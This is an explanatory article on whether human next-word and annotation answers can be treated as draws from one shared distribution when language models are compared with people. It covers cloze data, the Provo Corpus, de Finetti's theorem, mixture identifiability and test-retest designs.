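# Treating people's answers as draws from one distribution: the assumption in language modelling, and when it fails

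## What does it mean to treat people's answers as draws from one distribution?

In the next-word task, which psychologists also call the cloze task, people read the start of a text and write the word they think comes next. Psychologists have used it since the 1950s to measure how predictable a word is. More recently, researchers have used it to check whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, spread their guesses over possible words the way people do. People often disagree about the next word. *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports at least 100 online answers for each sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% of people wrote "hive", 19% "swarm", 9% "bee", 8% "nest" and 6% "wasp". The rest gave answers such as "sting", "hornet" and "disease". People agree more on some other sentences. For example,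 94% wrote that the baby whose face puckered had eaten something "sour".

Researchers who use such answers usually assume that the answers are independent draws from one probability distribution, so that each person has the same 43% chance of answering "hive". This is the shared-distribution assumption. Some researchers who rely on it say they cannot easily verify it. The doubt matters because answers can vary for two reasons. A sentence may leave every reader with several plausible words, or different readers may favour different words.

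### How a language model comes to have a distribution too

The context, c, is the text that a person or a model sees before answering. Given c, a language model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, gave the bee sentence to Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The five most likely tokens from a version with 2.8 billion parameters were "swarm", "bee", "h", "was" and "colony", where "h" may be the start of "hive" and "was" the start of "wasp". "Hive", the word that most people chose, therefore ranks third at best.

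People write whole words, so a fair comparison needs whole words from the model too. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, sampled many continuations of each context c from a model and kept the first complete word of each. They took 1,000 samples per context from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 40 per context from larger models. The share of samples whose first word is w estimates the model's probability for that word, q(w|c). One can also compute this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the word's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

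A model's samples are independent draws from one distribution by construction, because its weights stay fixed and no sample affects the next. Forty people's answers may not be, and nobody can inspect the probabilities behind them. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, therefore call the human distribution "an implicit or even hypothetical object".

### Individual and pooled distributions

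If one person were asked for the next word again and again, with no memory of her earlier answers, the long-run shares of her answers would give her individual distribution, p_i(w|c), where i stands for the person. The spread within this distribution is within-person variation. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) attribute to Smith and Levy's *Cloze but no cigar* (2011) the view that each answer in a cloze task is a sample from that person's own subjective distribution. We have good reason to expect some spread in it, because speakers may have several things they could want to say and several ways of saying each. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that both sources of variety operate in a single person asked repeatedly as well as across a population.

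Between-person variation arises when individual distributions differ. Stable differences are called annotator heterogeneity, where an annotator is anyone who supplies an answer, whether a next word, a label, a rating or a preference. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) contrast between-person with within-person variation, using an invented fact-checking task in which two annotators judge each claim twice. On a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one annotator answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, because they differ in medical knowledge. On a claim about Venus, one annotator answers "true" and later "false" because of tiredness or distraction. In this task, both kinds of variation are errors around a correct label. The next-word task has no such correct label, but the distinction still applies.

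The pooled distribution is the average of the individual distributions in a population. Suppose a population has two members. One would write "hive" with probability 0.8 and "swarm" with probability 0.2, and the other would write "hive" with probability 0.1 and "swarm" with probability 0.9. The pooled distribution gives "hive" a probability of 0.45 and "swarm" 0.55, which matches neither member's distribution.

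Disagreement of this sort also occurs when people label texts, where researchers long treated it as noise to remove, usually by majority vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, named the opposing view. Human label variation is disagreement in which more than one answer is plausible, as opposed to error, such as a slip of attention. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views involved cannot all hold. In her account, majority voting makes sense for a question like whether "learn" is a verb, but often does not for whether a comment is toxic. Her definition covers several causes, including an ambiguous text, an unsure annotator and a real difference of opinion. An ambiguous text could leave every annotator with the same distribution over labels, whereas a difference of opinion means that their distributions differ. So a researcher who accepts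 human label variation still has to decide whether to treat the annotators as sharing one distribution.

### From a pile of answers to an estimate

Statistically, the assumption is that the answers to a context are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that learning one person's answer does not change the probabilities for anyone else's. Identical distribution means that every person's answer is drawn from the same distribution, p(w|c).

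Both parts do work in the arithmetic. Let n people answer, and let n_w of them write the word w. Independence allows the researcher to multiply the probabilities of the separate answers, and identical distribution puts the same p in every factor, so the probability of the whole pile is the product of p(w|c) raised to the power n_w, over all words. The maximum likelihood estimate is the distribution that makes this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms, one maximises the sum of n_w log p(w|c) while keeping the probabilities' total at 1. At the maximum, n_w / p(w|c) has the same value for every word that someone wrote, which forces

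p(w|c) = n_w / n.

The best estimate is simply the share of people who wrote the word. Psychologists call this share the word's cloze probability.

An estimate from few answers is coarse. With forty people, the smallest share above zero is 2.5%. If a word's true probability is 1%, the chance that none of the forty will write it is about two in three. Nair and Oh found that this coarseness loses useful information. GPT-2's probabilities predicted people's reading times better than cloze probabilities did, but the advantage disappeared when they estimated GPT-2's probabilities from only as many samples as there were human answers.

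To compare two distributions, the papers on next-word prediction mostly use the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_w |p(w|c) − q(w|c)|.

It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no words in common. The table below compares the real answers to the bee sentence with the predictions of an invented model that has a vocabulary of only four words.

| Answer | People | Invented model | Absolute difference |
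|---|---|---|---|
| hive | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| swarm | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| bee | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| colony | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| everything else | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Half of 1.04 is 0.52, which is the largest gap in probability between the two distributions for any set of answers. Here that set is "hive" together with everything else, which people produce 72% of the time and the model 20%. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) lists two advantages of the measure: it can be interpreted in this way, and it stays defined when one distribution gives a word zero probability. For comparison, Ilia and Aziz measured an average TVD of 0.64 between GPT-2 and people, and 0.42 between two halves of the same people's answers.

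### Who makes the assumption, and why

Baan and colleagues stated this assumption for labelling tasks. They studied natural language inference (NLI), in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They assumed that, for any item, annotators "draw their labels independently from the same Categorical distribution", which gives each possible label a probability. They presented this as more realistic than the common assumption that one label has probability 1, in which case a single annotator would be enough.

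Ilia and Aziz applied the idea to next words. For each context, they assume "a single underlying" distribution that captures human uncertainty, treat the responses as i.i.d. draws from it and estimate it by relative frequency. In their limitations section, they call this "an assumption we cannot verify easily" because they do not know whether all the participants had similar perspectives and backgrounds. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) repeat the caveat and apply it to training as well as evaluation, since they use people's answers for both.

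The appeal is easy to see in that second paper. A language model normally learns from running text, where most contexts occur once and therefore have one continuation, w*. The training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is −log q(w*|c). It is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the word that happened to follow. Groot and colleagues replace it with

−Σ_w p(w|c) log q(w|c),

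where p(w|c) is the share of people who wrote w. This loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal those shares, and training on it did move their models closer to people. The same shares then serve as the yardstick for evaluation, through TVD.

Without the assumption, a researcher with forty answers would have one draw from each of forty unknown distributions. The best-fitting distribution for each person would put probability 1 on the word that person wrote, which is useless for prediction. Treating the people as interchangeable makes the forty answers a sample from one distribution, which a model can be trained to match.

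### Three claims in one

The strongest reading of the assumption combines claims that can fail separately, and it helps to pull them apart.

One reading is that everyone has the same individual distribution, so p_i(w|c) = p(w|c) for every person i. All the variation in the bee answers is then within-person variation. A person who wrote "hornet" was as likely as anyone else to write "hive", and probably would have written it on another day.

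Another assumption is that the answers do not depend on one another. Whether this holds depends mostly on how researchers collect the data, and it fails more often than one might expect. Giulianelli and colleagues used stories from a Reddit forum where writers can read what others have already posted under the same prompt, which they suspect made the stories less varied. In a dialogue dataset they used, each annotator could write up to three alternative replies to the same conversation, and so could deliberately make them different. The number of replies can therefore be larger than the number of people who wrote them.

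The last claim is that the people asked represent the population of interest. Even a perfect estimate of how undergraduates finish a sentence may be a poor estimate of how English speakers in general finish it.

Whether a researcher needs to assume that people are identical depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a researcher picks people at random from a population and takes one answer from each, the answers are i.i.d. draws from the pooled distribution, however much the people differ, because the choice of person is part of the draw. The relative frequencies of the answers then estimate that distribution. Ilia and Aziz describe a good model as one whose probability for a word is close to the proportion of a population that would contribute it. The pooled distribution is enough for that goal, and their worry about participants' backgrounds is chiefly about which population the participants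 represent. The assumption that people are identical becomes essential once someone interprets the same frequencies as the uncertainty of a typical speaker.

### The Provo Corpus

Both next-word papers use the same dataset, so the plausibility of each claim depends partly on how that dataset was designed. Luke and Christianson (2017) built the dataset, called the Provo Corpus, to study prediction in reading. Their participants were 470 native English speakers at Brigham Young University in Utah, who took part for course credit. They were 18 to 50 years old, with a mean age of 21. The material was 55 passages of about 50 words each, from online news, popular science magazines and old fiction.

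The survey tool assigned each participant five passages at random. Participants first saw the opening word of a passage and an instruction to type the word "that you think will come next". Each later screen added the next word, until the passage ended. Each participant predicted about 227 words in all, and each word received about 40 answers, with a range of 19 to 43.

The corpus is a weak sample of English speakers at large. Peelle and colleagues recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their participants had a mean age of 40. They also asked for the first word that came to mind, rather than the word that "will come next". A student who takes "will come next" as a request for the safest guess may give less varied answers than one who writes whatever occurs to her, so the wording of the task also helps shape each person's distribution.

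Independence looks more plausible, at least within a single context, because each of the forty people answered an online survey without seeing the others' words. It is more doubtful across contexts. Largely the same forty or so people answered for every word of a passage, so a habit peculiar to a few of them can recur in dozens of neighbouring contexts. Participants also learned after each guess whether it was right, and may have adjusted to the author's style. Even when two people saw the same words, they had different records of right and wrong guesses.

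The published Provo file is of little use for testing the remaining claim, that everyone has the same individual distribution. The survey asked participants about their gender, age, education and language history. But the file of next-word answers, as Luke and Christianson describe it, lists only the responses to each context, how many people gave each one, and the resulting proportions, with no column identifying the participant. For example, one passage begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still". The most frequent continuations were "closed" and "covered", and 7% of people wrote "blocked", the word in the original passage. The file doesn't show what those same people wrote anywhere else. Plank urges the makers of datasets to release every annotator's labels separately, with identifiers and background information where they can do so responsibly.

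## Why can one answer per person not show whether people differ?

Imagine two worlds, each with a large population, where people complete the sentence "At breakfast she always drinks" with either "tea" or "coffee". In world A, everyone says "tea" with probability 0.6 and "coffee" with probability 0.4, so all individuals have the same distribution. In world B, 60% of people always say "tea" and the other 40% always say "coffee", so a tea-sayer's distribution doesn't overlap with a coffee-sayer's. The pooled distribution is the same in both worlds, 0.6 for "tea" and 0.4 for "coffee".

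### Forty people, one answer each

A researcher picks forty people at random and asks each of them once. In world A, each answer is like a toss of the same biased coin, so the number of "tea" answers follows a binomial distribution with mean 40 × 0.6 = 24 and variance 40 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6. In world B, each person's answer is fixed, but the researcher still chooses people at random. Each choice has probability 0.6 of picking a tea-sayer, and in a large population one choice has practically no effect on the next. The number of "tea" answers therefore follows the same binomial distribution. Any given count is as probable in one world as in the other, so no statistic computed from the forty answers can be evidence for one world over the other. Asking forty million people would give a very precise estimate of the 0.6, but the worlds would be just as hard to tell apart.

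One might expect a mixed population to give more varied answers, but it doesn't. Score "tea" as 1 and "coffee" as 0, write p_i for the probability that person i says "tea", and write p̄ for the average of p_i over the population. The variance of one answer from a randomly chosen person is then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + Var(p_i).

The first term on the right is within-person variation and the second is between-person variation. In world A they are 0.24 and 0, and in world B they are 0 and 0.24. One answer per person lets us estimate only their total, which is 0.24 in both worlds.

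The same problem affects the distance that Ilia and Aziz measured between two halves of the human answers. If each answer comes from a different randomly chosen person, the two halves will differ by as much in world A as in world B. The distance measures how noisy an estimate from about twenty answers is, but it can't show where the variety in the answers comes from.

Psychologists who design tests have known about this ambiguity for decades. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) contrasted a "stochastic subject" reading of the probabilities in test models with a random sampling reading. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the difference with an imaginary man, John, who has a probability of 0.7 of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. On the stochastic subject reading, John himself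 would get it right 70% of the time. On the sampling reading, 70% of people at John's level of intelligence always get it right and 30% never do. If each person answers only once, about 70% of people at John's level would be right on either reading, so the results cannot distinguish the two.

When each person gives one answer, the same set of answers can fit quite different accounts of what each person knows. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the length of a poem from which a friend has read out line 5. The median predictions came close to the best ones that real statistics on poems would allow, and they inferred that individuals know the distributions accurately. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, then simulated people who each remember only two examples. A simulated person discards any remembered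 poem shorter than five lines and answers with the length of the shortest one left, or guesses a little above five if none is left. The medians of these simulated crowds fitted the human data better than Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model did in six of eight domains. So a crowd's answers can reflect the distribution of poem lengths even if each member remembers only two poems.

The group medians fitted both accounts, so it took a new experimental design to distinguish them. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) replied with an experiment in which people's answers on one trial generated what they saw on the next. The results didn't fit the simulated people with two memories, and suggested that individuals do know a good deal about these distributions.

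### Designs that separate the worlds

The simplest remedy is to ask each person twice. Assume for now that a person's first answer doesn't affect their second. They then repeat their answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in world A and with probability 1 in world B. If twenty people all repeated their answers, world A would be very hard to believe, since the chance of that result in world A is about two in a million. For any population, the probability of a repeat is p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2Var(p_i), so for a given p̄, repeats become more common as people differ more.

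Next, suppose the researcher collects forty answers by asking ten people four times each. In world A these are still forty independent answers, and the number of "tea" answers has variance 9.6. In world B a person's first answer settles the other three, so the count is four times the number of tea-sayers among the ten. That number has variance 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and multiplying a quantity by four multiplies its variance by sixteen, which gives 38.4. With n people and k answers each, the general formula is

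nk·p̄(1 − p̄) + nk(k − 1)·Var(p_i).

The second term is zero when k is 1. It is also why error bars can be much too small when they are calculated as if repeated answers were independent.

Differences between people can also make a count vary less. If the researcher recruits a panel of 24 tea-sayers and 16 coffee-sayers from world B and surveys them every month, the number of tea answers is always 24, so its variance is 0. A fixed panel of forty people from world A would still give a variance of 9.6. For any fixed panel of n people, the variance is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i), which equals np̄(1 − p̄) minus the sum of (p_i − p̄)², where p̄ is now the panel's average.

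| Design | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Forty random people, asked once each: variance of the "tea" count | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| One random person, asked twice: probability of the same answer | 0.52 | 1 |
| Ten random people, asked four times each: variance of the "tea" count | 9.6 | 38.4 |
| The same forty people, surveyed repeatedly: variance of the "tea" count | 9.6 | 0 |

The variances differ because the designs differ in who answers when the survey is repeated. If new people answer, the differences between people contribute to the variance. If the same people answer again, those differences stay fixed and only the variation within each person's answers contributes.

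### One person's answers to two contexts

Researchers rarely ask the same person to complete the same sentence four times. They often ask one person to complete many different sentences, which can also reveal differences between people.

Pick a person i at random and show her two contexts, c and c′. Suppose that, given her own distributions, her two answers are independent. Then she writes w in the first context and w′ in the second with probability p_i(w|c) × p_i(w′|c′). To get the probability for a randomly chosen person, average this product over the population. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

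P(w, w′) = p̄(w|c) × p̄(w′|c′) + Cov[p_i(w|c), p_i(w′|c′)],

where p̄ is the pooled distribution and the covariance is taken across people. It is positive when people who favour w in one context also tend to favour w′ in the other.

If everyone shares one distribution in each context, the covariance is zero for every pair of words. It is also zero if the two answers come from two people picked separately at random, however much people differ. The shared-distribution assumption can therefore be tested only with several answers from the same person. If it holds, one person's answers will be no more closely related than answers from two strangers.

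For example, suppose the people of world B also complete a sentence about a snack with "biscuit" or "cake", and two thirds of the tea-sayers and a quarter of the coffee-sayers write "biscuit". Out of every hundred people, 40 write "tea" and "biscuit", and 10 write "coffee" and "biscuit", so the pooled probability of "biscuit" is 0.5. If the two answers were independent, the probability of writing both "tea" and "biscuit" would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The real joint probability is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.1. It can't be calculated from a file that lists the tea and biscuit totals separately.

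A recorded fact about each person, such as their age, can substitute for a second answer. If 75% of older people and 45% of younger people write "tea", then people do differ, even though each of them answered only once. But this method detects only differences that correlate with something the researcher recorded. In world B, the people who say "tea" and the people who say "coffee" might not differ in age, schooling or home town.

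Finding no covariance is weaker evidence than finding some, because people can differ even when the covariance is zero. If some people always write "bus" in a sentence about travel and the others always write "train", and this habit is unrelated to their choice of drink, the joint probabilities equal the products even though people differ in which travel word they write. The test does detect such differences when the two contexts are the same and w′ is the same word as w. The covariance is then the variance of p_i(w|c), which is zero only if everyone has the same probability of writing w.

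All of this assumes that a person answers afresh each time. Someone who remembers writing "tea" may write it again to be consistent, and a population of such people in world A would look like world B. Borsboom and colleagues recall a thought experiment from a textbook by Lord and Novick, in which the experimenter brainwashes the person between answers. Since nobody can do this, they conclude that no test can establish that a probability found across people also holds within each person. They are right about the strict claim, but a researcher can make memory a less likely explanation by using different contexts or leaving weeks between the questions. A gap of weeks also helps with passing states such as tiredness, which can make a person's answers on one afternoon correlated even if she has no lasting difference from other people.

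### What de Finetti's theorem does and does not license

De Finetti's theorem, a well-known result about exchangeable sequences, may seem to justify the shared-distribution assumption without any of these tests. A sequence of answers is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability, so that "tea, tea, coffee" is as probable as "coffee, tea, tea". Bruno de Finetti first proved the theorem for two-valued outcomes in 1929, according to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025). *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) states that an endless sequence of two-valued outcomes is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. It is as if someone first drew a number p at random and then produced every answer by tossing a coin that lands on "tea" with probability p. Only one distribution for p, usually written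 μ, fits each exchangeable sequence. Hewitt and Savage later extended the theorem to outcomes with more than two values, so it also covers words.

By de Finetti's representation theorem, if the researcher has no reason to think that the order of her respondents matters, and could imagine recruiting more of them without end, she can calculate as though their answers were independent draws from one unknown distribution. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, presents the theorem as a result about a person's beliefs. Bayesian Spectacles' *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem* explains that someone who judges the answers exchangeable must also be certain that the share of "tea" answers would settle to some long-run value. The distribution μ represents the researcher's uncertainty about that value.

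In the theorem, p describes the whole sequence of answers, and the theorem doesn't imply that each respondent has this distribution. When a researcher picks people at random and asks each one once, p is the pooled share, which is 0.6 in both worlds. Here the mixture μ describes only the researcher's uncertainty about that share, not how people in the population differ.

μ has a different meaning if the endless sequence comes from a single person. Suppose we pick someone at random and keep asking her, again assuming that she forgets each answer. Then μ is the distribution of individual probabilities across the population. In world A, it puts all its weight on p = 0.6. In world B, it puts weight 0.6 on p = 1 and 0.4 on p = 0. Only one μ fits, so endless answers from many people would reveal it.

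The theorem holds only approximately for finite samples, which all real samples are. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat a small counterexample by the statistician Persi Diaconis, equivalent to a panel of one tea-sayer and one coffee-sayer who answer in random order. "Tea, coffee" and "coffee, tea" each have probability ½, so the pair is exchangeable. But no mixture of i.i.d. sequences can produce it, because p would always have to be 0 to rule out "tea, tea" and always have to be 1 to rule out "coffee, coffee". The panel of 24 tea-sayers and 16 coffee-sayers has the same property in a milder form. After one "tea", the chance that the next panellist says "tea" falls from 0.6 to 23/39, or about 0.59, whereas in a mixture of i.i.d. sequences one "tea" can never make the next less likely.

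*Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (2019) studies data in which every answer may come from a different distribution. Shuffling the answers makes them exchangeable, but doesn't in general turn them into a mixture of i.i.d. draws.

The approximation is very good when the sample is a small part of a large population. Diaconis and Freedman proved a bound on the error that, measured in TVD, is ck/n, where c is the number of possible answers, k is the number of answers collected, and n is the length of the longer exchangeable sequence that they begin. For forty people from a town of 100,000 and a choice between tea and coffee, the bound is 2 × 40 / 100,000 = 0.0008. When the forty people are the whole population, as with the fixed panel, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because TVD never exceeds 1.

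### How much a few answers per person reveal

Nobody can answer the same question for ever, so it matters how much a researcher can learn from k answers per person. If person i answers "tea" or "coffee" k times, the probability that she says "tea" exactly x times is

(k choose x) · p_i^x · (1 − p_i)^(k − x).

This expands to a sum of powers of p_i, none higher than p_i^k. Averaging over the population therefore leaves only the averages of p_i, p_i², and so on up to p_i^k, which are the first k moments of the distribution of p_i across people. Two populations that agree on all k moments give the same distribution of data from k answers per person, however many people take part.

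One answer per person is only enough to estimate the first moment of p_i, which is the pooled share. Two answers per person also let us estimate the second moment, and therefore the variance of p_i, which shows whether everyone has the same p_i if there are enough people. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large set of coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter of the coins land on each of the four possible sequences of heads and tails, nearly all of them must be close to fair. If their probabilities of heads varied much, more coins would have landed on two heads or two tails.

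To describe how people differ, a researcher needs more answers from each person. In world C, half of the people say "tea" with probability 0.4 and the other half with probability 0.8. In world D, 80% of people say it with probability 0.5 and the other 20% always say it. In both worlds, the pooled share is 0.6 and the variance of p_i is 0.04. If everyone answers twice, 40% of people say "tea" both times, 40% say it once and 20% never say it in either world, so a researcher needs a third answer from each person to tell the two worlds apart.

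| "Tea" answers out of three | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 33.6% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Even then the difference is small. Among forty people, the expected number who say "tea" exactly twice is 13.4 in world C and 12 in world D, and random variation can easily hide a gap of that size.

Plotting each person's own share of "tea" answers exaggerates the differences between people when each person gives only a few answers. In world A, 13% of people would say "tea" four times out of four and look as if they always say it. Tian and colleagues instead estimate the moments first and then look for a spread that matches them. They measure error as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. With enough people giving k answers each, their method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, while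 the error from plotting each person's share shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They also prove that, for any method, some population will leave an expected error above 1/(4k), no matter how many people take part. For four answers each, that is about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) describes another approach, maximum likelihood, which picks the spread that makes everyone's counts most probable.

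The task is easier if the population consists of a few types of people, with everyone of the same type sharing a distribution. For m types and a yes-or-no question, there are m unknown probabilities and m − 1 unknown shares, because the shares must add up to 1. That makes 2m − 1 unknowns, and each extra answer per person supplies one more moment. Teicher showed in 1963 that 2m − 1 answers per person are enough in this binomial case, according to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022). *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that the same number is enough for answers of any kind, and that 2m − 2 can be too few, as they are for the two types in worlds C and D.

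The number of answers per person is "enough" here if no other mixture with m types or fewer gives the same distribution of answers. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) shows that a researcher who can't put a limit on the number of types needs 2m answers per person. It also shows that three are enough for any number of types if the types are linearly independent, which means that no type's distribution is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. Two are enough in a case like world B, where each type gives an answer that the other never gives.

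When the only answers are "tea" and "coffee", at most two types can be linearly independent. The next-word task has thousands of possible answers, so many more types can be. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher show that distributions picked at random over d possible answers are linearly independent with probability 1, as long as there are at most d of them. Real speakers' distributions are not picked at random, and many may be nearly alike, so this result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that their types are linearly independent. Vandermeulen and Scott cite an earlier result that each person can answer three different questions instead of completing the same sentence three times, provided that the types are linearly independent on each question and each person keeps the same type throughout.

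These results give the number of answers each person must provide when the number of people is unlimited. For yes-or-no answers, *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (2012) presents an algorithm that recovers k types from 2k − 1 answers per person, but its guarantee requires a number of people that grows exponentially with k. For five types and nine answers each, that number is above fifteen million, although fewer people may be enough in practice.

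## How can the assumption be tested?

Dividing the annotators at random into two groups and comparing the groups' answers can't show whether people differ, as we saw with worlds A and B. Apart from chance, both halves of a mixed population have the same mix, so the groups' overall answers tend to be similar even if individuals differ. With forty people in two groups of twenty, the difference between the groups' shares of "tea" has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in both worlds, and this shrinks toward zero in both as the groups grow.

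Splitting does work if the researcher groups people by their answers to a different question. In the earlier example, tea-sayers were much more likely than coffee-sayers to write "biscuit" in the snack sentence, so groups sorted by drink would differ on snacks. This requires a record of who gave which answer. All the tests below need that record, and some need much more.

### Asking the same person again

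People repeat their own answers more often when they differ from one another, as the breakfast example showed. With any number of possible answers, the rate at which people agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which two strangers agree by

Σ_w Var[p_i(w|c)],

the variance between people, summed over the possible answers. The test compares the two rates.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) collected the data for this comparison. From each of four labelling tasks, they chose fifty items on which earlier annotators had disagreed a good deal. Online workers labelled the items twice, two weeks apart.

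| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.23 within people and 0.04 between them. Kappa was higher within people in every task, as we would expect if people differ, but the gap is modest. Two people disagreed 33.3% of the time, while one person disagreed with herself 25.8% of the time. At face value, about three quarters of the disagreement between people on these items is variation that also occurs within a single person.

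Memory could make the gap too large. If everyone shared one distribution but copied a remembered answer on 22% or 23% of the items, the whole 7.5-point gap would appear. A change of opinion has the opposite effect, because someone who firmly believed one thing in March and another in April looks inconsistent, although she may have differed sharply from her neighbours on both dates. A longer delay reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for opinions to change. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which consistency fell as the delay grew, one with delays from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. Forgetting and changes of mind would each produce that pattern. Testing at several delays would help to separate them, because memory should eventually stop having an effect. If self-agreement levelled off well above the rate of agreement between strangers,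 lasting differences between people would be the most likely reason.

Abercrombie and colleagues also wanted to classify individual items. If annotators keep their own answers when asked again but disagree with each other, the item should be subjective. If they also change their own answers, it should be ambiguous or difficult. By this rule, 14.5% of items were subjective and 36.5% ambiguous. Two researchers read the items and classified them by judgement, but they often disagreed with each other, and their classifications did not explain the agreement rates. Because there were only sixteen annotators, the averages deserve more trust than the classifications of individual items.

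One person's answers can vary widely over time, as an extreme case shows. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". Shvets annotated each myth three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The kappa for where segments began was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the myth, but the kappa for their functions was only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain the low agreement on functions, because Shvets had devised them. But the low figures exaggerate the change. In two of the myths, the sequence of functions was much the same in each reading, but the functions often began one step earlier or later, which a line-by-line comparison counts as disagreement. Because Shvets was the only annotator, the case can't show whether people differ from one another.

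### Comparing one person's answers to different contexts

A researcher can test the assumption without repeating questions by asking each person many different ones. If everyone shares a distribution in each context, one person's answers should be no more closely related than two strangers' answers (see the previous section).

For next words, a simple version of the test would score each participant by how often she writes the most popular answer. The researcher would then check whether a participant's score on some passages, relative to the scores of other people who read them, predicts her score on the remaining passages. In the Provo Corpus, each participant answered for about 227 words. If the average participant gave the most popular answer 40% of the time, chance would move an individual's score by about three percentage points, so someone whose true rate was 50% would stand out clearly.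 A low score might also reflect boredom on the day, so participants should ideally answer the two sets of passages on different days.

Anthropologists developed a related test forty years ago for a different purpose. They often interview people about a culture without knowing the correct answers themselves. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assumed that each question has one correct answer, the same for everyone in the culture. Person i knows it with probability D_i, her "competence", and otherwise guesses among the L possible answers. Two people then give matching answers with probability

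D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L.

For example, two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 should match on 70% of true-or-false questions. After a correction for guessing, the match rate of any pair is the product of their competences, here 0.4. The test can therefore detect a culture with two rival sets of answers, because people would match well within their own camp and badly across camps, and no single list of competences could reproduce that pattern.

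Romney and colleagues check the pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of underlying factors that can account for a table of match rates. A single answer key should produce one dominant factor. They tried the method on 41 students and 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first factor had a weight (eigenvalue) of 13.95, and the second had 2.71. The method recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers from the students' responses alone. The exception was the false claim that the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, which most students believed.

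But a group can share an answer key without sharing a distribution. A student with a competence of 0.9 answers a true-or-false question correctly 95% of the time, and one with a competence of 0.1 does so 55% of the time. The students' competences, calculated from their actual scores, had a standard deviation of 0.19. With 40 equally hard questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the students probably did differ. If they had all shared one distribution for each question, there would still have been one dominant factor, but their competences would have been equal apart from chance. Testing the shared-distribution assumption therefore requires checking the spread of the competences as well as the number of factors.

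The model can handle questions with many possible answers, but it is poorly suited to next words because it treats every answer except the correct one as a guess. Someone who writes "swarm" in the bee sentence hasn't tried and failed to think of "hive".

A more flexible approach is to train a program to recognise who gave an answer, then test it on items it has not seen. Chen, Hong and colleagues did this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), using data from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which four annotators labelled 500 NLI items and wrote an explanation for each label. Chen and colleagues converted each label and explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the item's own embedding, so that the program would rely less on what the item was about.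 They trained the program on 250 items and tested it on the other 250.

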